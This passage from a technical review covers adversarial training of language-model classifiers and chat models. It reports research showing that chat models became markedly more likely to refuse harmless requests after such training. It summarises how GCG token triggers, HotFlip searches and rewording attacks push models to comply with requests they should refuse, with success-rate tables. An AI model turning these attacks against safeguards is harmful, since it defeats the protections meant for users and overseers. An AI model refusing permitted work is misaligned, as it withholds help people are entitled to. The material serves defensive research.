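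3. Move $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten any $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ that is longer than $\epsilon$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ fixed, and compute the loss on the original reviews plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the perturbed ones.
5. Update the weights to lower this sum.

In a linear classifier, training against continuous attacks could also protect against token attacks. Suppose the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative" by 2 on some review. This lead changes by at most 5 per unit of distance in embedding space. The worst perturbation of length 0.2 cuts the lead to 1, which raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31. A token swap at a distance of 1 could cut the lead by 5 and change the answer. If training reduces the slope from 5 to 1.5 and keeps the lead at 2, the same swap can cut the lead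 by at most 1.5, so it can't change the answer, even though training only used perturbations up to length 0.2.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states at a chosen layer instead of the embeddings. In step 1, the developer runs the classifier up to that layer and saves the resulting vectors. In steps 2 and 3, the developer changes those vectors and runs the remaining layers, then updates the weights as before.

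He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained text classifiers against embedding attacks and latent attacks. Their embedding attack took ten steps of 0.005, with a limit of 0.05. Their latent attack took eight steps and changed only the vectors of the last 20 tokens, close to where an added trigger would go. They estimate that the attack accounts for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training (LAT).

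### Classifiers trained on vectors and attacked with tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the idea on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the model complied with a request it should refuse. CAT made every model more robust on average to three attacks that produce text, including GCG. Their second method, CAPO, uses the same kind of perturbations with a different loss. When they fine-tuned one model with CAPO but without the perturbations, it became no more robust, so CAPO's gains depended on them.

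They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported $p$-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only about four models, all versions of Gemma 2B.

He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about classifiers. They ran GCG with Howe and colleagues' settings on 100 texts per task. The table gives GCG's success rate after each kind of training. The last column is for He and colleagues' own form of LAT, which takes less compute.

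| Task and classifier | No defence | CAT | LAT | R2D2 | Cheaper LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 8% | 2% | 58% | 15% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | not given | 29% | 11% | 8% |
| Matching passwords, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | not given | 88% | 4% | 52% |

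On film reviews, training on vectors gave strong protection against a search over tokens, and LAT did better than R2D2, which trains on GCG triggers. All the trained classifiers were still at least 94% accurate on ordinary texts. But R2D2 ran for only four to seven rounds of attack and training, and He and colleagues note that more rounds might improve it. LAT's advantage over CAT is also hard to interpret, because LAT updated all the weights and CAT updated less than 1% as many.

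LAT barely reduced GCG's success on the password task, while R2D2 almost eliminated it. R2D2's training attacks appear to have come from the same set of texts used in the test, which may have helped it, but this is unlikely to explain the 84-percentage-point gap.

The lower-compute version of LAT runs the attack on a copy of the classifier with 25% of the neurons removed from the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens separately). It also freezes the classifier's weights and trains only a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. Together, these changes reduced the FLOPs per training step by 16% on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 31% on Pythia compared with full LAT, an average of 29.6%. Measured running time fell by 31.8% on Pythia but only 12.7% on Qwen.

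The choice of neurons to remove matters a great deal. He and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then remove the neurons with the lowest scores. On film reviews with Pythia, GCG then succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 26% when the training attack used the full classifier. GCG's success rate rose to 95% when the same number of neurons were removed at random, and to 89% when half the neurons were removed by score. A training attack that takes less compute is therefore useful only if its perturbations still work on the full classifier.

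The correction also has to cover enough of the text. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered 20 tokens. The classifier computes its answer from the last token's vector, but attention in later layers carries changes from the other tokens into that vector.

### What continuous training misses

Token triggers are only one kind of text attack. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested adversarially trained chat models against GCG, several methods of rewording a request, and unaltered requests. Their own method, MixAT, first rewords a training text and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings, training covers

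$$\big\{\mathbf{e}(x') + \boldsymbol{\delta} \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\big\}.$$

All batches use embedding perturbations, and about half use reworded texts instead of the originals. The table gives success rates on Zephyr-7B for 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

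| Training | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GCG triggers (R2D2) | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Rewordings | 55% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings and perturbations in separate batches | 10% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed rewordings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG triggers | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

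CAT protected well against GCG but much less against rewriting. Training on rewordings alone was instead weak against GCG. Most of the improvement came from using both kinds of attack, since even training on them in separate batches reduced the last column to 22.5%. Perturbing the reworded texts themselves improved the result by only three more requests.

The pattern was similar on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. But MixAT protected less well than CAT against GCG on Llama 3 8B, where GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time after MixAT and 7.5% after CAT.

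Dékány and colleagues also tried generating all the training attacks on the original model in advance, instead of generating fresh ones during training. The share of requests on which any attack succeeded roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3. Adding GCG triggers to 10% of the training samples increased Zephyr's training time from about 2 hours to 16 on the same processor, so developers still have a strong reason to prefer continuous attacks.

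Some of the robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests. Zephyr answered 98.8% of a set of such requests before adversarial training, 74% after MixAT and 50% after CAT. A chat model can resist attacks by refusing more often, but a classifier that gives one answer too often loses accuracy when tested on two balanced classes.

### Does robustness carry over between kinds of attack?

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which put the retrieved passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. These models are closer to classifiers than chat models are, and it is clear when an attack on them has succeeded. For example, a token swap attack on a reranker succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage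 to first place.

Researchers trained each model with a one-step embedding attack, HotFlip token swaps or inserted text, and combined these methods with training on simple edits such as typos. They then attacked all the models with a HotFlip beam search that tested 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted the attack as successful if the score rose.

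Each cell gives the average number of steps the HotFlip search needed, then the success rate of inserted sentences. A failed search counts as 512 steps.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 31.2% | 62 / 21.1% | 94 / 2.3% |
| Embedding perturbations | 17 / 28.2% | 76 / 20.1% | 123 / 2.0% |
| Token swaps | 18 / 30.2% | 178 / 21.8% | 258 / 2.0% |
| Inserted text | 16 / 10.2% | 52 / 0.2% | 142 / 0.03% |
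| Combined | 24 / 10.4% | 151 / 0.3% | 272 / 0.03% |

Attackers using token swaps needed 7% to 31% more steps after embedding training. Training on swaps nearly tripled the number of steps for the reranker and the reward model. Neither method gave much protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps. The combined method gave broad protection, although a specialised method sometimes did better against the attack it was trained on.

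Embedding training slightly improved the retriever's and reranker's performance on ordinary texts and left the reward model's unchanged, so a developer may want to use it even if the protection is modest.

These gains look small next to He and colleagues' results, probably in part because of the attack budget. He and colleagues' GCG attack tested 1,280 triggers per text, equal to five steps of Tamber and colleagues' search. That longer search, HotFlip, still succeeded on 97.6% of targets against the embedding-trained reranker and 92.7% against the reward model. Tamber and colleagues warn that short attacks can make models look more robust than they are. HotFlip could also edit the whole passage, while GCG could only add ten tokens. A longer GCG attack on the film-review classifiers would show how much of LAT's protection remains.

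### A theory of why it can work

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on the input, at least in a very simplified model. The input contains $N$ examples of a regression problem. Each example pairs a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ with a number $y_i = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i$, and the model must predict the number for a new vector without being told $\mathbf{w}$. It multiplies every vector by an embedding matrix $W$, then applies one attention layer without the softmax.

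In training, the attacker can move each embedded example $W\mathbf{x}_i$ by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker can instead move the last $M$ original vectors by up to $\rho$, as a stand-in for a trigger at the end of a text. Fu and Wang show that the expected error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

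where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions. For a fixed $W$, a larger training perturbation $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller. Uneven stretching makes it larger. With $\epsilon = 1$, the fraction $\sum_i \sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is 1 for singular values of 1 and 1, but about 15 for 2 and 0.5.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, starting weights of a particular form and an embedding space with no more dimensions than the input. It also replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. Training can also change $W$, so a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee a smaller bound in practice.

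The larger difficulty is that the test attack is itself continuous. Token swaps could count as continuous attacks if each token is a one-hot vector, because any two of those are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and a limit of $\rho = \sqrt{2}$ would permit every swap. But one-hot vectors aren't normally distributed and classifying reviews isn't linear regression, so the theorem offers a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that a real classifier will resist triggers.

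Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also suggests why robustness can reduce accuracy. The prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows with $W$ fixed. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly robust but useless, and its error is part of the constant term $O(1)$, which never goes away.

Fu and Wang used the result to design a variant of CAT that penalises uneven singular values. Across six chat models, ordinary CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 11–85% to 3–24%. With the variant, the rate was lower than with ordinary CAT on four models and higher on two. The variant gave less weight to the adversarial loss than CAT did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect, so the role of the singular values remains uncertain.

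### Why the protection has gaps

The perturbations used in training and the texts available to an attacker form very different sets. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary, and suppose the attacker adds $m$ tokens to a text of $n$ tokens. The two sets are

$$\big\{\mathbf{e}(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta} : \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n\big\} \quad\text{and}\quad \big\{\mathbf{e}(x; a) : a \in \mathcal{V}^m\big\}.$$

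The first is a norm ball around each embedding, containing all the points within distance $\epsilon$ of it. These balls contain no text with an added trigger, however large $\epsilon$ is, because the perturbed text still has $n$ positions and a trigger adds more.

The balls that limit perturbations in continuous training are usually too small to include token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times $\epsilon$.

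Training on such perturbations can protect a classifier only by changing how it behaves outside the balls, because the training doesn't include the triggers it will meet. In the linear example, a smaller slope helps at every distance, but a neural network can become flat around its training texts and remain steep further away. This may be why the training does protect classifiers, but unevenly.

In the password task, the attacked text is especially far from the original. The inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token trigger makes up a third or more of the attacked text. The same trigger is a much smaller part of a film review of several hundred tokens. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the trigger is about as long as the input.

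The effect of the limit on perturbation size is clearer in tests with word substitutions. *Searching for an Effective Defender* used TextFooler to attack BERT classifiers of news topics. Accuracy under attack was 19.1% without a defence, 24.8% after training on embedding perturbations with a small limit, and 38.6% after training on texts with substituted words. With a looser limit, embedding training beat the previous best defence by 13.6 percentage points.

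Larger balls can include changes that reverse a text's meaning, in which case the developer trains the classifier to give the wrong answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger limits generally made chat models more robust but less useful. Some defences avoid this problem by replacing the ball with the region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. That region contains every permitted substitution and leaves out most other vectors, but the developer has to guess which synonyms an attacker will use. These defences also don't help with triggers, which can contain any token.

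Rewordings need a different solution because they can change most of a text's tokens at once. Xhonneux and colleagues found that some trained models refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. The requests used in training had mostly been commands, so the balls lay around one style of writing. MixAT adds balls around reworded texts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, go further, generating varied, likely texts with a separate language model and applying continuous attacks to those. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. Simple rewordings and translations still succeed against those earlier methods, which they attribute to training data that covers too little of what people might write.
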